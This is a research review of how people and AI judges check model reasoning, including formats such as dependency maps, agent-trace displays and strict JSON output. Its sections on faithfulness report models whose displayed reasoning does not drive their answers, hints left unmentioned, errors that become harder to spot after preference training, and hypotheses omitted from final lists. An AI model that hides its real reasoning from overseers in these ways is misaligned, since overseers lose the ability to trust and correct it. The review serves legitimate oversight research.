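The false-alarm rates matter more when the model is usually right. The following illustrative calculation assumes that 5% of answers are wrong and that people behave as they did in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, where about half the answers were wrong. An overseer flags an answer by naming a faulty step or saying they can't tell.

| Per 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Plain chain of thought | Least-to-Most |
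|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 46 | 46 |
| Correct answers flagged | 73 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 39% | 19% |

People catch the same number of errors with both formats, but they raise 125 more flags with Least-to-Most. If each flag led to a full check of 27 minutes, as in the earlier example of company accounts, checking the extra flags would take about 56 hours. The share of flags that are justified barely changes, to 40% with the plain chain of thought and 19% with Least-to-Most, if we use the scores for naming the right step (95.5% and 90.5%) instead of the share of errors noticed. If half the answers were wrong, those shares would be 92% and 82%, so the choice of format would matter much less.

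These figures are very uncertain because they are based on so few false alarms. With two false alarms in 26 judgements, the true false-alarm rate for the plain chain of thought could be from 1% to 25%, and the share of flags that are justified could be from 16% to 84%. For Least-to-Most, that share could be from 10% to 41%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from this experiment which format would waste less time.

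### Why the two results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because plain chain of thought is the only format they both tested. Lim and colleagues tested six formats, none of them a dependency map. A plan or a list of smaller questions divides the reasoning into parts, but it doesn't draw a line from each result to the numbers it came from.

The two experiments also used slightly different versions of the plain chain of thought. Lim and colleagues displayed every format as a list of numbered steps, usually about four, so their plain version already had some structure. People noticed 92% of the errors in it, which left little room for improvement. The plain text in the other experiment had up to seven steps, and people caught at most 82% of the errors.

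The most important difference between the two studies may be whether the content stayed the same across formats. Zhou and colleagues took one solution, labelled its facts, steps and calculations, and displayed the same material in four ways. Lim and colleagues had the model solve the problem again for each format. The first design tests the effect of rearranging an existing answer with software, while the second tests the effect of requiring the model to reason in a particular format, which can change the content as well as the layout. A graph could therefore help people check an answer even if telling the model to plan first does not help.

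Interactivity is another possible explanation, because students in one experiment could step through a solution, while those in the other read a fixed page. A larger experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that interactivity alone isn't enough. They gave 204 people online either an interactive argument map of a model's reasoning or the same statements as text with headings and bullet points, which is a stronger baseline than a block of prose. People answered 15 puzzles, read the model's reasoning for each, and could then change their answer. The model argued for a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

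Some participants were given puzzles in words, such as working out when a person could have visited a park from an hourly list of that person's activities. Others were given visual puzzles, such as choosing the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The table shows how the results changed with the map, in percentage points.

| | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model's wrong answer | 14 fewer | no clear difference |
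| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 13 more | 23 fewer |
| Rejected the model's correct answer | no clear difference | 19 more |

The map helped people with word puzzles but hindered them with visual ones, although both groups could expand, collapse and explore it in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest that a map suits word puzzles because each box matches a step in the logic. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to compare descriptions in the boxes with shapes in a separate picture, and many participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself. Participants also spent less time on each visual puzzle with the map (28 seconds, compared with 37 with text), so they may have felt they understood the reasoning without checking it.

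In the word puzzles, the benefit appeared only on hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 percentage points less often. This may be why formats made so little difference to whether people noticed errors in the short solutions used by Lim and colleagues. But only one easy question had a wrong answer, so the comparison between easy and hard questions is uncertain. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people who said they enjoy thinking hard.

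On hard questions, the map probably also led people to reject more correct answers. Four of the ten hard questions had wrong answers. The published figures show that people followed those wrong answers 20 percentage points less often but made right decisions only 6 points more often overall, which implies that they rejected correct answers about 4 points more often. At those rates, the map would improve decisions only if the model were wrong more than about 16% of the time. This threshold is rough because the 4-point figure is an estimate and could easily be zero, but it is still a reason to measure false alarms before using such maps with a reliable model.

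As in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people's preferences were a poor guide to which format helped them. The map helped with word puzzles, although people found it less satisfying and more demanding than text. It did harm on visual puzzles, where people found it more satisfying and engaging. Ratings and performance did agree for arithmetic, where the students who used the interactive graph gave it the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and also performed best.

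The evidence so far favours drawing a map of an existing written argument over asking the model to write in a more elaborate format. No experiment has yet varied the map, the step buttons and the model's prompt separately. Chen and colleagues report that their interactive tool helped people locate errors in much longer chains of reasoning, but the tool combines a diagram with automated checks.

### Checking the work of web agents

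All of these puzzles take about a minute to check. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software such as a web browser, can leave records of dozens of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such records.

The researchers first studied 12 employees of a technology company using the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

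The researchers then designed three shorter formats by hand and tested them on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before:

- A flowchart has a box for each important action, with arrows showing the order. The arrows don't show which claims depend on which, so it isn't a dependency map.
- A cited summary explains the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots.
- A specification lists the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent says it met, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

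| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct results judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on wrong results | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because the agent can take sensible steps in a sensible order and still misread a price. The specification draws attention to the assumptions behind the answer, such as whether the family lives locally. But each format came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. With 23 judgements per format, the differences could also be due to chance.

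In a fairer follow-up test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one, balancing the tasks between the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of which were wrong. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one.

The published averages are precise enough to recover the counts behind these percentages. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results in each condition, but raised two fewer false alarms with the new display. They also caught errors faster with it, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271. When they missed an error, however, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

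The ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong. This is realistic, since software that summarises an agent's work would often repeat its mistakes. But it meant that people couldn't find an error using the specification unless they followed a link and checked the evidence. Some participants redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays.

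*HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages that led to an agent's answer, highlights the relevant parts, and lets the user change a search or a filter without leaving the tool. In one task, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The page showed the wrong location in a highlighted box, and the user could correct it there. The tool links an answer to its sources, as a dependency map does, but it doesn't show the steps between them.

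Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the tool for four answers and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. They had to submit a correct answer of their own, not just notice errors.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a wrong AI answer | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Right after a correct AI answer | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
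| Average time when right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the savings in time are unlikely to be. Both tools for checking agents therefore made people faster and more confident without clearly helping them find more errors. Faster checking still helps, because overseers can check more answers in the same time. That benefit disappears if the extra confidence leads them to check each answer less carefully. The participants knew that researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than they would be at work.

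### Problems the reader can't solve

Overseers may increasingly have to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) created this situation by giving high-school graduates problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each of the 125 participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, in one of five formats, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

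| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 46% | 25% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 49% | 34% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read arguments for and against an answer were more suspicious than those who read the full chain of thought, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 7 points more of the correct ones. Even the extra suspicion could be due to chance, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

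That suspicion could still be useful if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a correct one. But if only 5% of answers were wrong, only about 9% of the answers people rejected would be wrong when they saw the full chain of thought, and about 8% when they saw both sides.

Some reasoning did seem better than none. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they gave the right verdict 59% of the time with the full chain of thought, 57% with arguments on both sides, and 47% with only the answer, where guessing would have given 50%.

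## Do structured answers win more trust than they deserve?

The worry that structured formats create unearned confidence combines three claims: people like structured answers more, believe them more, and check them less. Ratings can test only whether people like a format, and a format could be popular without doing any harm. Researchers have to test belief by counting how often people accept right and wrong answers, and checking by recording what people read and open.

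### A format with good ratings

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a format meant to let people check each step of a solution separately. The model labels every piece of its solution as a fact, question, goal, premise, intermediate result or final answer. It also adds cross-references, so a premise such as "w = 1 + 8" carries the number of the earlier piece it relies on. Users can click a piece to highlight everything it depends on. If they find a mistake, they comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

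In the user study, 80 people recruited online checked four solutions to school arithmetic problems, two right and two wrong. They saw either the tagged steps or a plain chain of thought, then rated the system.

| | Tagged steps | Plain chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
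| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 (35%) | 24 of 43 (56%) |
| Wrong solutions put right, among those people | 36% | 60% |

Only the gains in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Schröppel tested only whether these ratings were higher with tagged steps. By a standard calculation, the gain in usefulness would have missed the usual threshold in a test for a difference in either direction.

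The three results on performance all favour the plain chain of thought, but chance could explain each one. With tagged steps, the true share of solutions judged correctly could be anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 5 points higher. The paper reports the counts of people who recognised a wrong solution only as sample sizes for the last measure. A gap as large as the one between those counts would arise by chance roughly one time in fifteen, so it deserves a larger test.

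The ratings can show that people would be willing to use the format, but not that it helps them find errors, because someone who misses an error doesn't know it and may still find the system very useful. Both groups rated their trust at about 6 out of 7, although half of the first answers they saw were wrong. Stated trust is also only a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

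The study can't isolate the effect of the layout either. The model wrote a new solution for each format, and its tagged solutions were about three times as long, partly because of the labels. The study by Lim and colleagues has the same problem. Students in that study also preferred formats that didn't help them most.

### Bold type, headings and lists

Much larger data sets show what people like when they compare ordinary AI answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

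| | Feature alone | Allowing for other formatting | Also allowing for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headings | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% (could be chance) |

These effects are small for a single vote. An 11% rise in the odds turns a 50% chance of winning into about 53%. But the effects can still change rankings, and one model fell from third place to 24th when the researchers adjusted for formatting.

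The votes don't prove that formatting caused the preference, since an answer with more bold type may also be better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjustment made the rankings more accurate.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked five AI models to choose between two versions of the same content that differed only in formatting. A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but with so few pairs, that is too close to an even split to show a preference.

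A preference for certain formatting is fairly harmless when two answers are equally good, but it matters more if it makes a wrong answer beat a right one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models by giving wrong answers a persuasive feature that the right answers lacked. The table shows how often each model still chose the right answer.

| Feature of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
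|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, step headings and labels | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Assertive wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Invented citations | 79% | 71% | 51% |

Formatting rarely misled these models, but invented citations often did. However, the formatted answers were to arithmetic problems, which a model can solve for itself, while the answers with invented citations were to factual questions. Formatting might do more harm when the judge can't work out the answer. Warning the models about citations raised their scores to 91%, 83% and 75%, so an organisation that uses a model as an overseer can easily fix part of the problem by adding a warning.

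The result for citations may be more relevant to structured formats than the result for headings, because a dependency map often attaches a source to every claim, like the "source: log" labels in the checkout example. These labels are useful to an overseer who opens the log but could mislead one who doesn't. A 2024 study cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as AI ones.

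Preferences can also affect future answers, because developers train models to write what people prefer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed one small model through its training and had other AI models judge its solutions to arithmetic problems. The judges accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. Reading the model's reasoning led them to reject 72% of these wrong answers before the model was trained on preferences, and 60% afterwards. The model's errors had become harder to recognise from its reasoning, although the study followed only one model on one kind of problem.

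### Reasons make answers more believable

Most evidence on whether people believe an AI's answers concerns explanations in ordinary prose. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The study predates today's chatbots, whose explanations are more fluent.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with chatbot answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

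| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Rating of the justification, correct answer | 2.6 of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answer | 2.8 of 7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. People also rated the explanations of wrong answers about as highly as those of right ones (5.51 and 5.52), so their ratings didn't help identify errors. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why people accepted wrong answers so easily.

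People may defer to an AI's reasoning even when they know the AI lacks an important fact. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted which job candidates a company would hire. In the second half of the experiment, they could see each candidate's score for personality, the most important factor, and knew the AI couldn't. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

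Learning the personality scores improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning from the AI and by 15.0 points when they saw the long version. Part of that difference may arise because the reasoning had already helped people slightly in the first half, so they started from a higher accuracy. Brief and long reasoning produced nearly identical results, which suggests that having reasons matters more than how many there are.

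There is evidence that reasons make an answer more believable, but much less that layout adds to this effect. In interviews for *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis* (Sun et al., 2026), researchers said that structure made them trust an AI tool more. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) could over-trust wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. But Schröppel's tagged steps didn't clearly raise trust, and the argument map that Wang and colleagues tested made people follow fewer wrong answers on word puzzles. The evidence doesn't yet show that boxes or labels make the same reasons more believable.

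### When do people check less?

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also recorded signs of how much people wanted to check the AI's answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. When a wrong answer came with sources, people opened at least one 28% of the time without an explanation and 22% of the time with one. The overall effect of explanations on opening sources could be due to chance.

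Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may overstate how much the sources helped, because people who choose to open a link may be more careful anyway.

One theory is that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who developed this theory in 2023, held that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the recommendation easier to verify. For example, finding a route through a maze may be slow, but checking a route that somebody has drawn is quick. An explanation that merely describes the route as the best one wouldn't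 save any of that work.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help with checking AI answers. Each of 162 people checked 15 answers to questions about news articles on wildlife research, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third had an AI explanation. The detection and false-alarm rates below are new calculations from the published averages.

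| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarms | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time when right | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the help, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The AI explanation got the highest rating for usefulness, although its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. It also led people to miss the most errors. It made reaching a verdict easy, but checking the answer was still hard because people in that group couldn't see the article. The instructions may have added to the problem by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer.

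The explanation also produced the fewest false alarms, which matters if the AI is usually right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, and a missed error were as bad as a false alarm, the paragraphs would be better than the explanation only when more than about 26% of answers were wrong. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold would fall to about 3%.

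The effort account implies that a cross-reference in a structured format helps if it takes the overseer to evidence that settles the point. A cross-reference to another of the model's claims makes the argument easier to follow, but doesn't make that claim easier to check. Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit when AI models judged answers. The judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they were given outside information, such as disagreements with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not when the justification was reworded.

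### Making people think first

Another way to prevent unearned trust is to make people reason before they accept an answer. Prompts or delays that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. For example, a prompt might ask people for their own answer first, or for a reason the AI might be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such prompts reduced over-reliance more than explanations did.

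*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A designer who went by user ratings and kept only the best-liked version would therefore have discarded the most effective one.

Prompting people to think first has limits, though. Zhu and colleagues note that these prompts reduce over-reliance but don't help people rely on the AI when it is right. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which the prompts made people defer more to the AI, or left physicians so tired of alerts that they paid less attention. In the hiring experiment, everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's, yet its reasoning still made them more likely to agree with it.

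If an overseer fills in part of a matrix before seeing the model's version, any benefit might come from this interruption rather than from the matrix.

### When structure lowers trust

Structure could also lower trust, by exposing a gap in the reasoning that prose would hide. Visible flaws did lower trust in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT generated for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

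Missing steps are harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation for a moral judgement about a situation described by a picture and a short text. The researchers had added flaws to some of the explanations.

| Flaw in the explanation | People who reported an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
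| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Among people who saw a flawed explanation, trust averaged 2.0 for those who reported an error and 3.1 for those who didn't. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the AI may have looked harder for errors.

A structured format might make a missing step as noticeable as a contradiction by giving each step a labelled place. Park and colleagues found something similar when AI models checked explanations. When asked a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the missing steps. When given a list of error types that included omissions, they found 79% without raising more false alarms. When the question focused on omissions, they found 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

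This works only if the gap stays visible. A model that must fill every cell may write something plausible in one that should be empty. Short entries such as "fits" also leave little room to express doubt, which could make errors harder to notice. In the same experiment, people noticed errors 50% of the time when the explanation used cautious words such as "might", and 41% when it used words such as "definitely", though their trust hardly changed. The experiment tested only explanations in prose.

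Researchers could test whether structure exposes gaps or creates unearned trust by showing people the same sound and flawed answers in prose and in a structured layout. In an invented example, people might accept 80% of the sound answers and 70% of the flawed ones in prose.

| Accepted in the structured layout | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 79% of sound answers, 45% of flawed ones | The layout exposes gaps |
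| 60% of sound answers, 50% of flawed ones | The layout makes people suspicious of everything |
| 90% of sound answers, 80% of flawed ones | The layout wins trust it doesn't deserve |

The argument map that Wang and colleagues tested came close to the first pattern on word puzzles, but not on visual ones.

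## Does a required format record the model's reasoning or change it?

An overseer can check whether the argument in a structured answer is sound from the argument alone. To find out why the model gave that answer, the overseer needs the displayed reasoning to be faithful, because it may have had nothing to do with how the model reached the answer.

Suppose the owner in the checkout example had asked, "Did the new version break the checkout?" and the model agreed because the question suggested it. The matrix would list the installation, the card payments and the other shop, but not the suggestion. The owner could still catch the wrong time, but wouldn't learn that the model tends to agree with what people suggest, and so wouldn't know to watch for this in its next answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats faithful and valid reasoning as separate research goals.

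### How a structure can come after the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the question through the displayed reasoning to the answer. A model can also go straight from the question to the answer and still write reasoning that fits. With a matrix, the model only has to rate the cells so that its chosen hypothesis has the least evidence against it. The result can look exactly like a matrix that determined the answer, so an overseer has to change something and observe the effect to tell them apart.

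*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed for chains of thought in 2023. Applied to the checkout matrix, they would be:

- Ask for the answer without the matrix. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the matrix.
- Put a mistake in the matrix and let the model continue from there. An answer that depends on the matrix should change.
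- Reword the cells without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the cells with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the contents of the cells weren't necessary for it.

No single result is conclusive, because a model will get an easy question right with or without a matrix. The order of the parts is also evidence, because a model writes from beginning to end and an answer at the top can't depend on a matrix below it. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write in JSON, a format that labels each part of a text for software, it put the answer before the reason in every response to one task.

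### How faithful is displayed reasoning?

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in their chain of thought. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025, and Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

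*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites more encouraging work from 2025, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not get the answer without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

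All of this concerns ordinary text. The most direct test of structured formats is *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure. In one task, the model marks each item of a grading rubric as true or false for a student's chemistry answer, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. The researchers had 12 models fill in the structure and give an answer. They then edited the structure, for example by reversing a true/false mark, and asked for the answer again. A model that relied on the rubric would change the grade to match.

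The table shows averages for the 12 models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | Structure | Answer matched the structure | Answer matched before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Check a statement against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predict a program's output | Record of each step | 46% | 23% |

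Many answers didn't follow from the structure above them even before any edit, much like the conclusions of the British analysts who contradicted their own matrices. Agreement before the edit was also a poor guide to whether a model relied on the structure. The answers of the largest model, Qwen3 235B, matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time before the edit, but matched both before and after it only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues think that capable models work out the output from the program itself rather than from the record.

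When researchers put a false value into a correct record, a model that ignores the edit, rereads the program and gives the right output has arguably done better than one that follows the record. But the models were generally even less likely to follow edits that corrected a wrong structure, and ignoring those edits has no such justification. The corrected cases may have been harder, since the model had already got them wrong once. Still, an overseer who fixes a cell in a model's matrix can't assume that the conclusion will change to match.

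Telling the models to treat the structure as authoritative had mixed effects. Having the model pass its structure to a program that applied the rule worked better, and in most cases cut the gap between the two columns to less than 3 percentage points. The structure then determines the answer, but a bad rule can still make that answer wrong. With an ACH matrix, the program would apply the faulty tally.

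Cross-references can also fail to support the reasoning that cites them. *RSAT* (2026) describes training small models on 1,000 examples in which each reasoning step cites cells in a table. Software had checked that the cited cells existed, but not that they supported the step. The models learned the format almost perfectly, but scored only about 22% on a measure of whether the cited cells supported their reasoning.

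None of this shows whether structured formats are more or less faithful than free text. Somov and colleagues tested only structured formats, and with the Qwen models' reasoning mode switched off. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) comes closer, because it applies the same faithfulness measures to one model's mathematics with and without a required step format. A second model divides the free text into steps afterwards. But the purpose is to test whether the measures still work without the format, not whether the format makes the reasoning more faithful.

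### Do structured techniques improve a model's hypotheses?

A structure that does influence the answer could improve or worsen it. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested this with HypoArena, a set of 988 cases from six fields. They took expert documents such as accident reports and research papers, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured analytic techniques to choose from, including ACH.

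Such questions have no single right answer, so the researchers ran a tournament. An AI judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, read a case and two sets of hypotheses, then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first set being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers then used a statistical model to convert the results into ratings around a baseline of 1,500. The gap between two ratings reflects how often one entrant beats the other.

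Nine models scored higher with the techniques and six scored lower. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scale works like chess ratings, a gain of 88 would raise a model's chance of winning an even match to about 62%, and a loss of 58 would lower it to about 42%. A model's performance without the techniques barely predicted whether they would help it (the rank correlation was −0.10).

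The published ratings show a clearer pattern when separated by field than when averaged overall. Each case in biomedicine, machine learning and social science called for one main hypothesis, while models could propose any number in finance, computer failures and accident investigations.

| Change in rating with the techniques | Three scientific fields | Three investigative fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | −25 | +25 |
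| Models that gained | 3 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 |

The techniques helped all 15 models more, or hurt them less, in the investigative fields than in the scientific ones. That makes sense, because intelligence agencies devised these methods to investigate events with several possible explanations. But the fields also differed in how many hypotheses the models could submit, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of ACH, because each model chose its own techniques.

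Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work and noticed what they call candidate compression. A model would identify several plausible explanations while using the techniques, then leave most of them out of its final list. An overseer who saw only that list would have an incomplete record of what the model had considered and a poorer set of hypotheses to choose from.

The ratings depend heavily on the judge. Experts compared 1,500 pairs of answers, and their overall ranking of the models was almost identical to the judge's (a rank correlation of 0.98), although agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. This agreement is better evidence for the broad order of the models than for a shift of ten or twenty points. The procedure also mattered. The hypotheses taken from the original expert documents came first out of 31 entries when the same judge scored each entry separately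 from 1 to 5, but eighth in the tournament. Neither procedure tested whether a hypothesis was true.

### The dispute over strict formats

Developers often require JSON or a similar format so other software can read a model's answer. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that such requirements made models reason worse. Llama 3 8B, for example, solved 75% of a set of school arithmetic problems in ordinary text, 65% when the researchers asked for JSON, and 49% when they also specified the fields. Strict formats did less harm, and sometimes helped, when a model only had to choose from a list of categories.

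That November, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, writing for .txt, a company that develops software for enforcing formats. Kurt pointed out that one of the original prompts included the instruction "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks with clearer prompts that included an example in the right format. Llama 3 8B did slightly better on all three when software enforced the format, by blocking any output that would break its rules, than without enforcement. On the task with the biggest gain, the model scored 73% with JSON requested only in the prompt and 77% with software enforcing it, a difference of six questions out of 150. It scored 66% in ordinary text, but with a different prompt. The rerun is therefore good evidence that bad prompts caused much of the harm, but weak evidence that enforcing a format helps.

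Later studies measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking caused most of the drop in performance. Six models with publicly available weights scored an average of 3.9 percentage points lower when asked for a format, and enforcing it lowered their scores by another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing or improved when asked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found the opposite pattern in three models tested on 200 school arithmetic problems.

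| Problems solved | Free text | Asked for JSON | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the conflict. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which gained 4 points when Verma asked for JSON on school arithmetic but lost 9 when Lee and colleagues asked for it on competition mathematics.

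Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a required format hurts performance when the model has little spare capacity. On easy arithmetic, JSON made no clear difference for any of four models. On competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86% in free text, 90% in a JSON format with one field for reasoning, and 55% in a long JSON format that also required the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Lee and colleagues used simple formats, which may explain why they found no loss for the same model.

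Much of Haiku's loss came from the length limit, which cut off about half of its answers in the long format. In a separate test, quadrupling the limit raised its score from 52.5% to 84%, compared with 88.7% in free text. GPT-4o-mini didn't have this problem but still lost 28 points, so the limit can't explain all of the losses.

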